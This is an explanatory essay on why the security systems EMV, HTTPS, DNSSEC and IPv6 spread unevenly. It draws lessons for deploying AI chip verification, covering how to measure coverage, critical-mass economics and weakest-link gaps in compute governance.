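# Why some security infrastructures are deployed widely and others stall for decades, and what this means for verifying AI

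## The four systems and the AI proposals they are compared with

In the mid-1990s engineers specified four technologies that could reach broad use only if many separate organisations each installed something: chips for payment cards (EMV), encrypted connections to websites (HTTPS), signatures for domain names (DNSSEC) and a larger stock of internet addresses (IPv6). Their coverage, meaning the share of a stated whole that each system protects, now varies widely. Chips handle over 90% of card payments made in person, according to *EMV® Chip At-a-Glance* (2022), a guide from EMVCo, which maintains the chip specifications. Signatures protect about 10% of domain names after almost 30 years, according to *Is Infrastructure Security an Internet Market Failure?* (Huston, 2024). Geoff Huston is chief scientist at APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry for internet addresses.

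Some researchers now want a system for checking where AI chips are and what they compute. Like the four older systems, it would depend on many equipment owners installing something, so those four are evidence about whether owners would do it.

### Chip payment cards (EMV)

A magnetic stripe holds the card's account number, its expiry date and a verification code written by the issuer, normally the cardholder's bank, when it made the card. The code is the same for every purchase, so anyone who copies the stripe can produce a working duplicate. Sullivan's *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards* explains that the simplest method requires only a computer, another card and a device that reads and writes stripes. In 2010, police in Las Vegas arrested a suspect over devices on petrol pumps that had collected data from more than 13,000 cards.

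A chip produces a new code for each payment. It combines the card data with a serial number or some other detail specific to the transaction, and encrypts the result with a secret key. The terminal passes the code to the issuer, which calculates what the code should be and compares the two. The issuer also checks that the code hasn't been submitted before, so a thief who records a payment can't reuse its code. The chip doesn't protect purchases made by typing a card number into a website, because it takes no part in them. A chip card that also has a magnetic stripe, so that it works in old terminals, still has the stripe's weakness.

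Switching payment cards from magnetic stripes to chips requires issuers to pay for new cards, merchants to pay for new terminals, and both to follow the same design. France had already shown that chips worked, and by 1994 every French bank card had one. But the French cards worked only in France, and several other European countries issued chip cards that also worked only at home, so travellers kept using the stripe. The common specification, EMV, came in 1996. According to EMVCo's *Why EMV®?*, it is named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, which wrote it, and Mastercard and Visa set up EMVCo in 1999 to run it. Card networks such as these had leverage over issuers and merchants because they set the terms on which both take part.

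### Encrypted web connections (HTTPS)

Without encryption, anyone who controls part of the network between a browser and a website can read or change the traffic. The browser also has no good way of knowing whether the right server replied. Netscape, which made an early browser, introduced HTTPS to protect payments and passwords. *The SSL Protocol* (Hickman, 1995) describes the underlying method.

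In that first version, the browser first sends the server random data as a challenge. The server replies with its certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that a cryptographic key belongs to a named website. The browser then generates a secret, encrypts it with the key in the certificate and sends it back. Only the holder of the matching private key can recover the secret, which both sides use to derive the keys for the rest of the connection. The server then proves its identity by returning the original challenge, encrypted with one of those new keys. A later protocol, TLS, has since replaced this one.

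The website's operator does the work, and the visitor does nothing because the browser already contains the necessary software. Until free, automatic certificates arrived in late 2015, the operator had to generate a key, prove control of the domain name by hand, usually pay a certificate authority, configure the server, and repeat it all every year or so (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019, *Let's Encrypt*). This was tedious, but the operator did not have to wait for anyone else. A shop that encrypted its checkout page had protection with every visitor from the first day.

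### Signed domain names (DNSSEC)

The Domain Name System, or DNS, translates names such as icann.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A phone or laptop sends its query to a resolver, often one run by the internet provider. The resolver fetches the answer from the servers responsible for that name and keeps a copy for later requests. The system dates from the 1980s, and its original design lets a resolver check little more than whether a reply appears to come from the right address, which is easy to forge. ICANN's *DNSSEC*, an explainer from the organisation that coordinates the naming system, describes an attacker who gets a resolver to store a false address for a bank's website. Anyone who uses that resolver to visit the bank's site then lands on an imitation and types in a password.

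*Domain Name System Security Extensions* (Eastlake and Kaufman, 1997) addressed the problem by attaching digital signatures to the entries themselves. The owner of a domain signs its records with a private key and publishes the matching public key. The level above vouches for that public key, as .org does for icann.org, and the root of the directory vouches for .org. A resolver that trusts the root key can follow this chain down to any name if every level has signed, but the root was not signed until 2010. If a signature fails the check, the resolver returns an error instead of the answer. DNSSEC does not hide any data, and Eastlake and Kaufman stated explicitly that they had not tried to keep queries confidential.

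Two largely unconnected groups therefore have to act. Domain owners must sign their names, and resolver operators must turn on validation, or signature checking. Users are protected only when both have done so. An article on CircleID (2012), a site for the internet industry, described each side as using the other's inaction as an excuse. DNSSEC's technical standing was not the problem, since Hoffman still calls it the best current practice for authenticating DNS data in *DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC)*, a standards document from 2023.

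### Internet addresses (IPv6)

IPv6 is an addressing system, not a security system, but it belongs in the comparison because it shows how an upgrade can stall even when engineers saw the need for it years in advance.

Every device that communicates over the internet uses a numerical address, and the older addressing scheme, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion. In the early 1990s, engineers could see that these addresses would run out. They published IPv6, which has vastly more addresses, in December 1995. APNIC's *What drives technology adoption in the Internet?* (2020) describes it as otherwise a modest refinement of IPv4. The industry expected fear of the shortage to complete the move to IPv6 well before IPv4 addresses ran out.

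Internet providers, online services and device makers all have to support the new scheme. Until they all do, those that have adopted it must run both schemes side by side, and nobody can switch off the old one until the slowest adopters have moved. Meanwhile, network operators learned to cope with the address shortage by putting many devices behind one shared address. APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024) estimates that some 30 billion devices now use about 3 billion visible IPv4 addresses.

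| System | Specified | Who must act | Whom it protects | Who could compel adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMV | 1996 | Card issuers and merchants | Whoever bears the loss from counterfeit cards | Card networks |
| HTTPS | 1995 (as SSL) | Website operators | Visitors to the site, and the site's own trade | Browser makers |
| DNSSEC | 1997 | Domain owners and resolver operators | Users of validating resolvers, when they look up signed names | No single party |
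| IPv6 | 1995 | Internet providers, online services, device makers | Nobody, in the security sense; it relieves a shortage of addresses | No single party |

The last column omits governments. A legislature could in principle order any of these changes within its own borders, but, as APNIC puts it, "no one is in charge" of the internet as a whole, which has no equivalent of a card network's rulebook.

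### Five terms from economics

A system has a *network effect* when it becomes more valuable to each adopter as others adopt it. A telephone is useless to the first household in a town to get one, and becomes more useful as other households get theirs. Similarly, as more people bought VHS video recorders, rental shops stocked more films on VHS, which made Betamax machines less attractive. Researchers who studied the economics of IPv6 at ICANN's request used the contest between VHS and Betamax to illustrate the effect in a talk at RIPE, a forum of network operators. Afnic, the registry for French domain names, attributes the benefits of both IPv6 and DNSSEC mainly to the network effect.

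Where that effect is strong, it can lead to a *coordination failure*, in which everyone would gain if all adopted, but nobody adopts because nobody gains by going first. Suppose all thirty members of a club dislike their messaging app and would gladly switch to a better one, but the first to switch would have nobody to message. If ten of them switch together because the club secretary insists, the eleventh may find enough company in the new app to follow without persuasion, and the twelfth then has a stronger reason to join. If so, the club's *critical mass*, the share of adopters above which the next person benefits from joining without outside help, is a third. Below that share, people need outside pressure or payment to join.

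One way to push adoption is a *liability shift*, a rule that moves the cost of a loss to whichever party has not adopted the safer system. Card networks used one for chip cards. In the United States, the banks that issue cards had generally borne the cost of fraud on in-person payments, according to the U.S. Payments Forum (2017), an industry body. Under Visa's *EMV Liability Shift*, from 1 October 2015 a merchant generally bore the loss instead if it accepted a counterfeit of a chip card on a terminal that could read only the magnetic stripe. The bank still bore the loss if the merchant had a working chip terminal or if the bank had never put a chip on the card.

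A *gatekeeper* is a party that many others must pass through and that can impose conditions on them, like a shopping centre that refuses a lease to any shop without sprinklers. Card networks and browser makers are gatekeepers. A certificate authority has almost nothing to sell if the main browsers do not accept its certificates, and Huston (2019), in *Network Protocols and Their Use*, says that getting onto the browsers' trusted lists is not easy. The dates show that having a gatekeeper does not explain everything in the table. Browser makers existed throughout the history of HTTPS, yet Aas and colleagues report that as late as 2015 between 55% and 70% of page loads were still unencrypted. The American liability shift came nineteen years after the EMV specification. A gatekeeper must also want the change enough to use its power, and the parties that depend on it must be able to comply at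 a bearable cost.

### Compute governance and AI verification

Developers train and run advanced AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, most of them in data centres. *Compute governance* means using control over, or information about, those chips and data centres to apply rules to AI development and use. Such rules do little if nobody can tell who is breaking them. *AI verification* refers to technical or physical ways of checking a claim about AI, such as a claim that chips sold to one country have stayed there. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives other examples: that a state's civilian computers are not doing military work, that nobody is building a superintelligence, and that a developer's training data contain no dangerous knowledge. The people with the evidence have strong reasons to keep it secret, so Harack proposes letting both sides inspect a program, then running it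 on the private data and releasing only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have already demonstrated such an exchange. Harack considers the protection built into current AI chips probably good enough for work of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. Harack would not assume that it is enough for state secrets or the most closely guarded trade secrets, because a determined effort by the United States or China might break it.

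The main reason to want all this before a crisis is that it takes time to build. Harack has in mind an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl, or a contest between great powers over systems that might give one of them a permanent military advantage, and says the likelihood of the worst outcomes is unknown. Governments negotiating after such a shock could agree only to rules they could check, and the chips already in use would be whatever companies had bought in the years before. A first version could start from existing technology, but Harack estimates that a robust one would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking, so that work should begin now.

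A few years would be very fast compared with the four older systems, and designing a system is separate from getting owners to install it. Harack expects the usefulness of verification to supply the incentive. That may be right for an AI company that wants to win over wary customers, but it is doubtful as a general rule. DNSSEC and IPv6 were useful too, but their benefits were spread over everybody while the adopters bore the costs. The party that must install AI verification equipment is also often the party under inspection, and may prefer that the equipment did not exist. None of the four older systems had this problem to the same degree. AI verification does have one advantage, which is that its potential gatekeepers include the designers of AI chips, and every buyer of those chips depends on them.

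## Measuring how widely a system is deployed

In December 2025 about 77% of China's internet users were using IPv6, but IPv6 carried only about 34% of the country's internet traffic. The Xinhua story *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿* (宫, 2026) took both figures from the same annual report. The two can differ this much because someone who counts as an IPv6 user may still get much of their data over IPv4. IPv6's share of traffic was also far lower on fixed lines (32%) than on mobile networks (71%), and fixed lines evidently carry most of the data.

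A coverage figure is therefore useful only if it is a share of whatever the system is meant to protect or replace. For chip cards, that means a share of purchases, since an unused card protects nobody. Where two parties must both act, the useful figure is the share of cases in which both did, because either party's share alone overstates the protection.

### IPv6: users, traffic and servers

Google measures the share of its users who reach its services over IPv6. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that this share first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a worldwide figure of 42% for 23 April. The Internet Society, a nonprofit for which Ford writes, averages figures from Google, APNIC, Facebook and the web-delivery company Cloudflare and gets 43%, so the Facebook and Cloudflare figures must average about 40%.

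APNIC gets its data by placing adverts through Google's network. Each advert runs a small test in the browser or app that displays it. Google places adverts where they earn most, so on a given day APNIC may collect many tests from Egypt and few from South America. To correct for this, APNIC calculates a share for each economy and weights it by the estimated number of internet users there. Suppose one country has 900 million users, 70% of them with IPv6, and another has 100 million, 10% of them with IPv6. If half the adverts ran in each, the raw average would be 40%, but the correct combined figure is 64%.

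APNIC thinks this weighting probably explains most of the difference from Google, because the two organisations' figures generally agree for individual economies. It suggests treating the two overall totals as the ends of a likely range. A reader of the article, Jordi Palet, objected that Google's figures leave out China and guessed that the true share was above 65%. That looks too high, because adding Chinese users at 77% would lift Google's 50% to only about 55%, even if they made up a fifth of the world's internet users. APNIC, which does include China, also gets a lower total than Google.

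Individual countries can differ greatly from the world average. Ford lists France at 73% and India at 72%, but Spain at 10% and Egypt at 4%.

Measures of traffic are mostly lower. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that IPv6 accounted for 29% of requests in 2025 for content available over both IPv4 and IPv6. The network engineer Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, dismissed Google's number as "us humans looking at youtube" and pointed to the Seattle internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to each other and IPv6 makes up about 10%. But a lot of traffic never crosses an exchange. Large video and software companies keep copies of popular files inside internet providers' own networks, as Palet noted, so a film may cross the exchange once and then reach thousands of viewers without crossing it again.

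Counting servers gives different figures again. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports that 54% of 5.3 million website hosts supported both IPv4 and IPv6 in August 2026. But among roughly a million high-ranking domains, only 30% offered their websites over IPv6 in March. Many of the hosts that support IPv6 belong to customers of large hosting companies that turned it on for everyone, so the count is a poor measure of how many site owners chose it. The range from 42% to 50% is the best available measure of how far internet users have moved to IPv6.

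### DNSSEC: two halves and their overlap

APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts validation at 36% and secure delegation at 7% in 2025. Validation is the share of users' queries that pass through a validating resolver. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* (2026) explains that this depends largely on which resolver an internet provider has chosen for its customers. Secure delegation is the share of domains that the owner has signed and whose signing key is confirmed by a record in the zone above. The 7% is lower than Huston's estimate of about 10% for signed names, possibly because some owners sign their domains without getting that record added.

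The 36% figure measures the behaviour of internet providers, not DNSSEC adoption as a whole, because a lookup is protected only if the domain is signed and the response is validated. If validation and signing were independent, about 2.5% of lookups (0.36 × 0.07) would have both.

That calculation pairs a random user with a random domain, but people don't choose domains at random. In the third quarter of 2026, 9.90% of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver, 1.1.1.1, were for signed names, according to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's published data. Using that figure instead of the 7% raises the overlap to about 3.6%. The actual overlap may be higher still, because some countries, most of them in Europe, have high rates of both signing and validation.

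Cloudflare also publishes a much lower figure for what it calls end-to-end security, 0.573% of queries in the same quarter. Cloudflare Radar, the company's statistics service, counts a query towards this figure only if the name is signed and the user's device either encrypted the query or indicated that it understands DNSSEC. The second condition concerns the connection between the resolver and the device, where an attacker could still alter an answer after the resolver has checked it. TechnologyChecker misleadingly presents the figure as the share of queries that DNSSEC protects. Cloudflare's *Some TXT about, and A PTR to, new DNS insights*, by Belson, Rodrigues and colleagues, explains that the 1.1.1.1 resolver validates every answer it can by default. It had therefore already checked nearly all the answers in the 9.90%.

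Even by that stricter test, 0.573% is surprisingly low. About 12.9% of queries were encrypted and 10.8% came from devices that understand DNSSEC, so between 12.9% and 23.7% met at least one of the two conditions. If those queries had been for signed names as often as the rest, the end-to-end figure would have been between 1.3% and 2.3%. Apparently devices with a protected last stretch look up signed names less often than other devices do. According to Belson and colleagues, Cloudflare's count at launch also left out encrypted queries that arrive through Mozilla and other large platforms. For the attack DNSSEC was designed to prevent, in which a resolver stores a false address, an overlap of 2.5% to 3.6% is the closer estimate.

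### HTTPS: page loads and sites

Google's Chrome browser records whether each page load uses HTTPS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of these loads using HTTPS climbed steeply until about 2020 and has since stayed at roughly 95% to 99% on most operating systems. Linux was the exception, at 84%.

Linux trails the other systems mostly because the count includes private sites, such as the settings page of a home router or a company's internal pages. Without them, Linux rises from 84% to nearly 97%, Windows goes from 95% to 98%, and Android and Mac exceed 99%. The 84% is therefore not evidence that Linux users visit careless websites. Private sites lag because their addresses may have no single owner to whom a certificate authority could issue a certificate. Millions of home networks, for example, use the address 192.168.0.1. Private sites are also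 less exposed, because an attacker has to be on the same local network.

Measuring HTTPS as a share of sites instead of page loads gives lower figures. On 18 July 2026, 90.1% of all websites sent visitors to HTTPS by default, compared with 96.5% of the 1,000 most popular, according to W3Techs' *Usage of Default protocol https as site element broken down by ranking* (2026). SIDN, the Dutch domain registry, examines every name ending in .nl, and its *Browser-side HTTPS support now almost complete* reports valid certificates for only 48% of those websites, many of which hardly anyone visits. Counting requests gives a higher figure. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) finds that 98.6% of requests made by people across Cloudflare's network used encryption, though only 86.8% of those from China, where Cloudflare has little presence.

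Page loads measure users' exposure better than the number of sites does, since a site without visitors exposes nobody. The number of sites is more useful for estimating how many operators still have work to do.

### EMV: cards, terminals and transactions

According to EMVCo (2026), 15.6 billion chip cards were in circulation at the end of 2025, over 70% of all cards issued, and more than 97% of in-person transactions used chips. The transaction figure comes from six card networks (American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa), each of which reports twelve months of payments. EMVCo warns that an annual total lags behind current use in places where chips are still spreading.

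A chip transaction needs both a chip card and a working chip terminal, so the share of transactions that use chips directly measures the overlap between the two. Nobody can measure the equivalent overlap for DNSSEC across the whole internet. The share of cards with chips can understate or overstate how much chips are used. Today it is lower than the share of transactions, presumably because many of the cards without chips are rarely used in shops. In the United States it was far higher at the end of 2016, when 52.2% of cards had chips but chips handled only 18.61% of in-person transactions, according to Stewart's *EMV Accounts for More Than Half of Major-Brand U.S. Cards*. Banks had issued chip cards faster than shops had got their terminals working. Terminal counts show what merchants have bought, but not how many customers have chip cards. This limits what can be learned from older EMVCo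 figures in Electronic Payments International, which put chip terminals at 73% of all terminals in Europe.

Even the 97% leaves out online purchases, to which much card fraud has moved.

| System | Whole | Coverage | Date | Main thing left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMV | Card payments made in person on six networks | Over 97% | 2025 | Online purchases |
| HTTPS | Page loads from public sites in Chrome | Nearly 97% to over 99%, depending on the operating system | October 2025 | Private sites and other browsers |
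| IPv6 | Internet users | 42% (APNIC) to 50% (Google) | March and April 2026 | Data that those users still get over IPv4 |
| DNSSEC | Lookups of domain names | 2.5% to 3.6% (calculated) | 2025 and 2026 | The stretch between resolver and device |

### When the unprotected remainder decides the outcome

Whether 97% coverage is nearly as good as 100% depends on whether an attacker can choose where to strike. When protection is gradual, each adopter adds some regardless of what others do. For example, if a bank signs its domain name, customers with validating resolvers are safer when they look it up, even if no other bank signs. When protection is only as strong as its weakest link, an attacker can do the same harm wherever protection is missing, so high coverage may achieve little until it is almost complete.

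HTTPS provides some protection on each site that uses it, but other protection depends on nearly every site using it. An encrypted login page keeps a password private no matter how other sites behave. But an attacker who wants to infect a particular person's laptop can use any single unprotected request to do it (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). If one page load in fifty is unencrypted, a person who opens 100 pages a day has an 87% chance of loading at least one unencrypted page (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). At 50% coverage the chance would be practically 100%, so raising coverage from 50% to 98% hardly helps against an attacker who can wait all day. At 99.9% coverage the chance falls to about 10%. The calculation assumes that unencrypted pages are randomly scattered, but in practice they cluster on certain sites and the risk varies from person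 to person.

This is why Chrome's developers kept working to reduce unencrypted connections after coverage had levelled off. Since October 2026, the browser has by default asked the user for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site. The older "Not Secure" label appeared only after the connection had exposed the user, and never appeared on pages that immediately redirected the visitor.

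Chip cards have a weak link too, because a counterfeiter can look for a terminal that still accepts the magnetic stripe. The 3% of in-person payments made without chips may account for much more than 3% of counterfeiting. No attacker is looking for gaps in IPv6 deployment, so its benefits grow gradually as it spreads, except for the saving from switching off IPv4, which comes only at the end.

### Choosing the whole for AI chips

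The deployment of AI verification could be measured as a share of all chips, data centres or computing power, depending on the claim to be checked. Counting chips makes sense for an export rule that chips must stay in the country of sale, because each chip can go missing separately. It does not make sense for a limit on training very capable models, since an old chip would count as much as a new one that does several times the work.

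Counting data centres is worse. Suppose a country has ten, one with 91% of the computing power and nine with 1% each. Inspectors who covered the nine small ones could report coverage of 90% of data centres but would have seen only 9% of the computing power. Counting only large data centres helps, but the result depends on the size threshold, and an owner could build just below it.

Computing power is the better total to use for such a limit, and data on it already exist. The research group Epoch AI estimates who owns the main AI chips made by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes the data set, which covers the largest American cloud companies, the AI developer xAI and Chinese customers. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts each model into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, by comparing their highest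 rated speeds for 8-bit calculations. The conversion is rough because a chip's real usefulness varies with the task.

By this measure, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Persuading five companies to install something sounds easy compared with persuading millions of domain owners. Covering 71% would be a good result if protection rose gradually with coverage, but a limit on training is closer to weakest-link, since a developer who wanted to evade it would use the other 29%. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide, so that share is about 4.6 million. By the same estimate, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million. The unverified remainder would thus exceed the combined total of these three leading developers, although it is spread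 over many owners and an evader would have to gather a large part of it in one place or link it up.

A measure of deployment should include both the share of computing power that is covered by verification and the largest amount of unverified computing power that any one developer could assemble. Coverage of 90% may be enough if that amount is too small to train a prohibited model, but otherwise even 99% may fall short. As with DNSSEC, deployment has two parts, so a chip should count as covered only if it can produce reports and somebody checks them.

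The total must also include legacy chips, those sold before any requirement took effect, and chips that nobody has switched on yet. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The figure of 16 million in operation assumes that chips take about three months to go from sale to use. A count limited to running data centres would miss the other 4 million.

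## Working out who pays, who gains and how many must join first

Coverage of 40% can mean that a system is about to spread to everyone, or that everyone who wants it already has it. A short push may be enough in the first case but is wasted in the second. It is therefore worth working out what each party would give up and gain by joining before choosing between a subsidy, a mandate and a penalty. Designers of internet protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange data, often skip this step. Levä and Suomi consider this a significant reason why protocols fail to spread, in *Framework for analyzing feasibility of Internet protocols*.

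### Why nobody goes first

In *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) assume that each user pays a fixed cost to adopt a security technology and gets a benefit that depends on who else has it. Adoption by a group is good for society if the members' total benefits exceed their total costs, but some members may still lose. Suppose three firms pay 5 each and receive benefits worth 12, 6 and 2. Together they are 5 better off, but the third firm loses 3. The other two could compensate it, but when millions of users each gain a little, it is hard for anyone to collect the money. A government could order the third firm to adopt, but would then have to cover its loss or face its resistance.

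A group may never form even if it would leave nobody worse off. If each user waits until joining would benefit them immediately, adoption can grow only if somebody gains by joining first, somebody else gains by joining second, and so on. Ozment and Schechter call a failure to start "the bootstrapping problem", and it is the same coordination failure as in the messaging club.

Economists disagree about how often adopters stay with a worse standard because each is waiting for the others to move. Ozment and Schechter discuss a model by Farrell and Saloner in which identical firms that know each other's interests always move to a better standard. The last firm would join if all the others had. The firm before it can foresee this and would join too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first firm, which joins at once. In this model, firms hold back only when they are uncertain about each other's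 interests. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that private bargains or governments can usually fix the problem. These objections are much more convincing when adopters are few and know each other than when there are millions of them.

### Calculating the critical mass

Four numbers are enough for a first estimate. Let *s* be what a party gains from the system on its own, *b* the extra it would gain if everyone else had the system too, *x* the share of parties that have already adopted, and *c* the cost. The party adopts when

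*s* + *bx* > *c*

and the critical mass is therefore (*c* − *s*)/*b*. Weber (2014), in *Facilitating adoption of Internet technologies and services with externalities via cost subsidization*, gives the same threshold for identical users, with any subsidy subtracted from the cost.

Suppose joining costs each party 10 and brings it a benefit of 2 regardless of who else joins, plus a network benefit that rises in proportion to coverage and reaches 20 at full adoption. The first adopter pays 10 for something worth 2. Once 40% have joined, the next party gets 2 + 20 × 0.4 = 10 and breaks even. At full adoption, everyone is 12 better off. If parties can leave as well as join, coverage shrinks to zero from anywhere below 40% and grows to 100% from anywhere above it.

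| Change | Calculation | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| None | (10 − 2)/20 | 40% |
| Cut the cost to 3 | (3 − 2)/20 | 5% |
| Add a companion product worth 7 to every adopter | (10 − 9)/20 | 5% |
| Impose a penalty of 8 on non-adopters | (10 − 8 − 2)/20 | 0% |
| Raise the cost to 25 | (25 − 2)/20 | 115% |

A penalty of 8 leaves the first party equally well off whether it joins or not, and a slightly larger penalty makes it join. A liability shift works this way, with fraud losses as the penalty. Let's Encrypt's free certificates worked differently, by cutting the cost of joining.

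A penalty and a cost cut may both start adoption, but they leave the early adopters in different positions. A party that joins to avoid the penalty still pays 10 for a benefit of 2, so until others follow, it is 8 worse off than if nobody had proposed the system. This gives it a strong reason to lobby against the rule. After the cost cut, it pays 3 for the same benefit and is only 1 worse off.

In the last row of the table, the critical mass is 115%, which means that even the last party to join would lose by joining. Better coordination would not solve this, and adoption will last only as long as somebody keeps paying for it or enforcing it.

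Where a critical mass does exist, the help can be temporary. Suppose a thousand parties join one at a time and a sponsor pays each just enough to break even. The first needs 8, the 200th about 4 and the 400th almost nothing. The sponsor spends about 1,600 in all, and the thousand parties end up 12,000 better off, not counting the subsidy. According to Weber, the aim of such a subsidy is to reach the "knee", the point at which the network effect takes over.

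### Six ways past the threshold

Ozment and Schechter list six kinds of intervention, and most of the examples below are theirs. The example of the switch on the ARPANET, the American military research network from which the internet grew, comes from *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026). The example of the joint launch of IPv6 comes from *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017).

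| Intervention | Effect in the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global mandate | Penalises every non-adopter | The ARPANET turned off its old protocol for everyone on 1 January 1983 |
| Partial mandate | Forces enough parties to join to reach critical mass | Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS |
| Bundling | Raises the benefit to early adopters | The designers of IPv6 included IPsec, an encryption standard |
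| Subnetwork adoption | Lets one organisation get most of the network benefit internally | Companies bought fax machines to connect their own offices |
| Coordination | Brings in enough parties at the same time | Competing online services and internet providers turned on IPv6 together |
| Subsidy | Lowers the cost | The US Department of Homeland Security paid for free DNSSEC software |

The short case studies are more informative than the list because two of the three interventions they describe did not spread beyond the group that adopted them first.

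SSH, which lets an administrator control a distant computer over an encrypted connection, was the success. It replaced older commands that exposed passwords to eavesdroppers, and it was easy to learn because it worked in much the same way. People mostly used it to reach their own organisation's servers, so one administrator could change both ends and get nearly all the benefit at once, without waiting for the rest of the internet.

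HTTPS adoption had stalled by 2006. Merchants had bought certificates, at between $20 and almost $1,000 each, because of the card companies' mandate. But fewer than 300,000 certificates existed, while .com alone had 40 million registered names. HTTPS did not spread from shops to other sites, probably because a blog gained almost nothing from shops having certificates. IPsec adoption was limited in a similar way, because companies used it to connect employees to the company network, which gave outsiders no reason to install it.

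So a partial mandate works only if the parties forced to join make joining more attractive to the rest. In the formula, *x* should count only the adopters that matter to the party deciding whether to join.

Bundling a technology with a companion product has a comparable weakness, because the companion adds little if it appeals mainly to parties that would have joined anyway. According to Lear (2014), in *Report from the IAB Workshop on Internet Technology Adoption and Transition (ITAT)*, bundling can help when the companion is cheap and immediately useful, because it attracts users until the other technology reaches critical mass. But *Adoption of bundled services with network externalities and correlated affinities* (2013) finds that the outcome depends heavily on whether the same users value both.

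### The extra cost of rejecting the unprotected

Systems that prove who sent a message face a further obstacle, which Ozment and Schechter illustrate with email. Bob, who checks signatures, receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. He cannot tell whether it is a forgery or Alice has not started signing. If he accepts such messages, his checking protects him from very little, but if he rejects them all, he loses contact with everyone who has not started signing.

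That loss is largest at the beginning and shrinks as others join. Suppose it would cost Bob 10 to be cut off from everybody, and proportionally less as more people sign. With the earlier numbers, he then gains by adopting and rejecting unsigned mail only when

2 + 20*x* > 10 + 10(1 − *x*)

which raises the critical mass from 40% to 60%.

The remedy is a reliable way to know who has adopted the protection. SSH programs record which servers have proved their identity before, and DNSSEC includes a signed statement of whether a domain signs its records. AI verification would need something similar, because an inspector who gets no report from a chip has to know whether it is an older chip that cannot send one or a newer chip whose owner has disabled reporting.

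### What the four numbers leave out

The formula treats all parties as identical, so it allows only two lasting outcomes, in which either nobody joins or everybody does. Real systems often stall when only some parties have joined. Suppose there are ten equal groups whose own benefits are 11, 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7, where a negative number means that the group finds the system a nuisance. As before, the average is 2, the cost is 10 and the network benefit is 20. The first group joins alone because its benefit of 11 exceeds the cost. This adds 2 to every other group's benefit, which raises the second group's from 9 to 11, so it joins too. Each arrival brings in the next group in the same way, until all ten have joined without any help.

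If the keenest group's benefit falls from 11 to 9, nobody joins. If it stays at 11 but the fourth group's benefit falls from 5 to 3, adoption stops at 30%. Either change lowers the average benefit only from 2 to 1.8. This sensitivity is one reason Guérin (2018), in *Network Technology Adoption*, considers outcomes so hard to predict from early observations. It is also one reason a survey of average willingness to pay is of little use.

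The formula also assumes that network benefit rises in a straight line. Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve that is steep at first and then flattens, because the first few connections often matter most. If the benefit still reaches 20 at full adoption but follows 20 × log₁₀(1 + 9*x*), the critical mass falls from 40% to 17%. Where protection depends more on the weakest link, most of the benefit comes late, and a benefit of 20*x*⁴ raises the critical mass to 80%.

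Their model also assumes that one party's adoption never harms another adopter. This assumption can fail in Internet routing. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can divert traffic. A network can check announcements against signed records of who may make them. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026) reports that even if 60% of networks checked, attempts to divert part of an address block would still succeed 40% of the time, and that partial deployment creates a new risk.

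The people who decide whether to adopt a system are often not the people who use it. Thaler gives the example of Explicit Congestion Notification, which lets routers signal that a link is congested. It failed in the early 2000s, when it made some home routers crash. Later, Linux and Windows servers began to accept it by default if a visitor's computer requested it. Support among the million most popular web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 65% in late 2014. Few site owners can have weighed the costs and benefits, so the relevant *s*, *b* and *c* were those of the people who set the defaults in the two operating systems. However, these defaults covered only servers, and most visitors' computers still did not request it.

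Substitutes lower the benefit of adopting a new system. IPv6, for example, became less urgent once networks could share addresses. A converter between the old and new systems can help the new one overcome the old one's lead, according to Sen, Jin and colleagues (2010) in *Modeling the dynamics of network technology adoption and the role of converters*, but Guérin warns that it can also hurt.

A security system can even leave its adopter worse off, because it sometimes blocks things that are not attacks. Brian Trammell, an internet engineer, analysed this in *Optional Security is Not*, a draft reviewed by Dawkins (2019). Suppose a check stops one attack in every million connections, but faulty settings make it block one legitimate connection in every 10,000. The user then suffers 100 needless failures for each attack stopped, and gains only if an attack would do more than 100 times the harm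 of a failed connection. Trammell saw network operators being cautious about such failures in routing. About 15% of core networks checked route announcements at the time, and two thirds of those ranked suspicious routes lower instead of rejecting them. By 2026 about 30% of networks checked announcements, according to *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026), although owners had certified more than 55% of address blocks.

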